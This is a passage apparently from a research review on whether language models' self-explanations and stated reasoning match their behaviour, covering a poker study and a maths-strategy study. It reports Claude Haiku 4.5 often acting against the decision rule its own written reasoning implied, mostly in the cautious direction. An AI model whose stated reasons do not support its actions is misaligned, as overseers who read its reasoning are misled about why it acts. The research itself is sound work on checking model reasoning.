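The models' own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But the other model's explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so most of it came from information that a capable outsider could supply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with people as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

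These results are compatible with the failure of Hu and colleagues' detectors. An explanation of a medical prediction can mention the patient's age or type of chest pain, which helps an observer guess what the prediction would be if those details changed. A list of the skills used contains far less information, especially when the list is the same every time.

### Stated decisions and stated reasons

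A solver can also report its decision accurately but give reasoning that doesn't support it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated the stated decision from the reasoning by having models play Texas Hold'em poker. When the models wrote their decision on a marked line, their action contradicted it in only 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

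A program that inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning flagged contradictions in 26.4 percent of Haiku's cases and 22.0 percent of Gemini's. It was often wrong because the models discussed several possible moves before choosing one. A program that searches a solution for task labels could make the same mistake by counting a label that the solver considered and rejected.

The near-perfect agreement was easy to achieve, since the models wrote the decision and the action in the same response and only had to repeat themselves. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. Wang asked the models to write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, and a rule. The rule was to fold if the chance was below that share, raise if it was more than 5 points above, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one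 case, Haiku estimated a 42 percent chance of winning and needed only 16.7 percent, so the rule implied a raise. Haiku called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 11.3 percent of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1 percent. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5 percent were too cautious, so they were not random arithmetic errors. In another experiment, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced the rate from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. Similarly, a solver could write the correct task label and then use a different method.

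### Accurate descriptions and useful guidance

An accurate description of how a problem was solved correctly may still be poor advice for the next attempt. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems. They extracted the main strategies from each solution, sorted them into 30 categories, such as `modular_arithmetic` and `case_analysis`, and then gave individual strategies to two small models as guidance.

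The strategies that appeared most often in successful solutions did not always work best as guidance. Advice on case analysis or setting up coordinates tended to work better when it came from a model's solution, while advice on prime factorisation or similar triangles worked better when it came from a person's. The mismatch between how common strategies were and how well they worked as guidance was smaller in stronger models. It fell from 0.238 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1.

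Some of this mismatch is unsurprising. A strategy can be common because many problems call for it. The researchers also scored strategies by the model's accuracy with the guidance rather than its improvement over no guidance, so a strategy for difficult problems could score badly even if it helped.

Guidance helped on average. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3 8B scored 67.3 percent without guidance, 70.7 percent with strategies from human solutions and 69.3 percent with strategies from model solutions. Choosing strategies by similarity in meaning gave 68.0 percent. The researchers' method, which also predicts whether a strategy will work for the particular model, gave 74.0 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain amounts to about two more correct answers per run.
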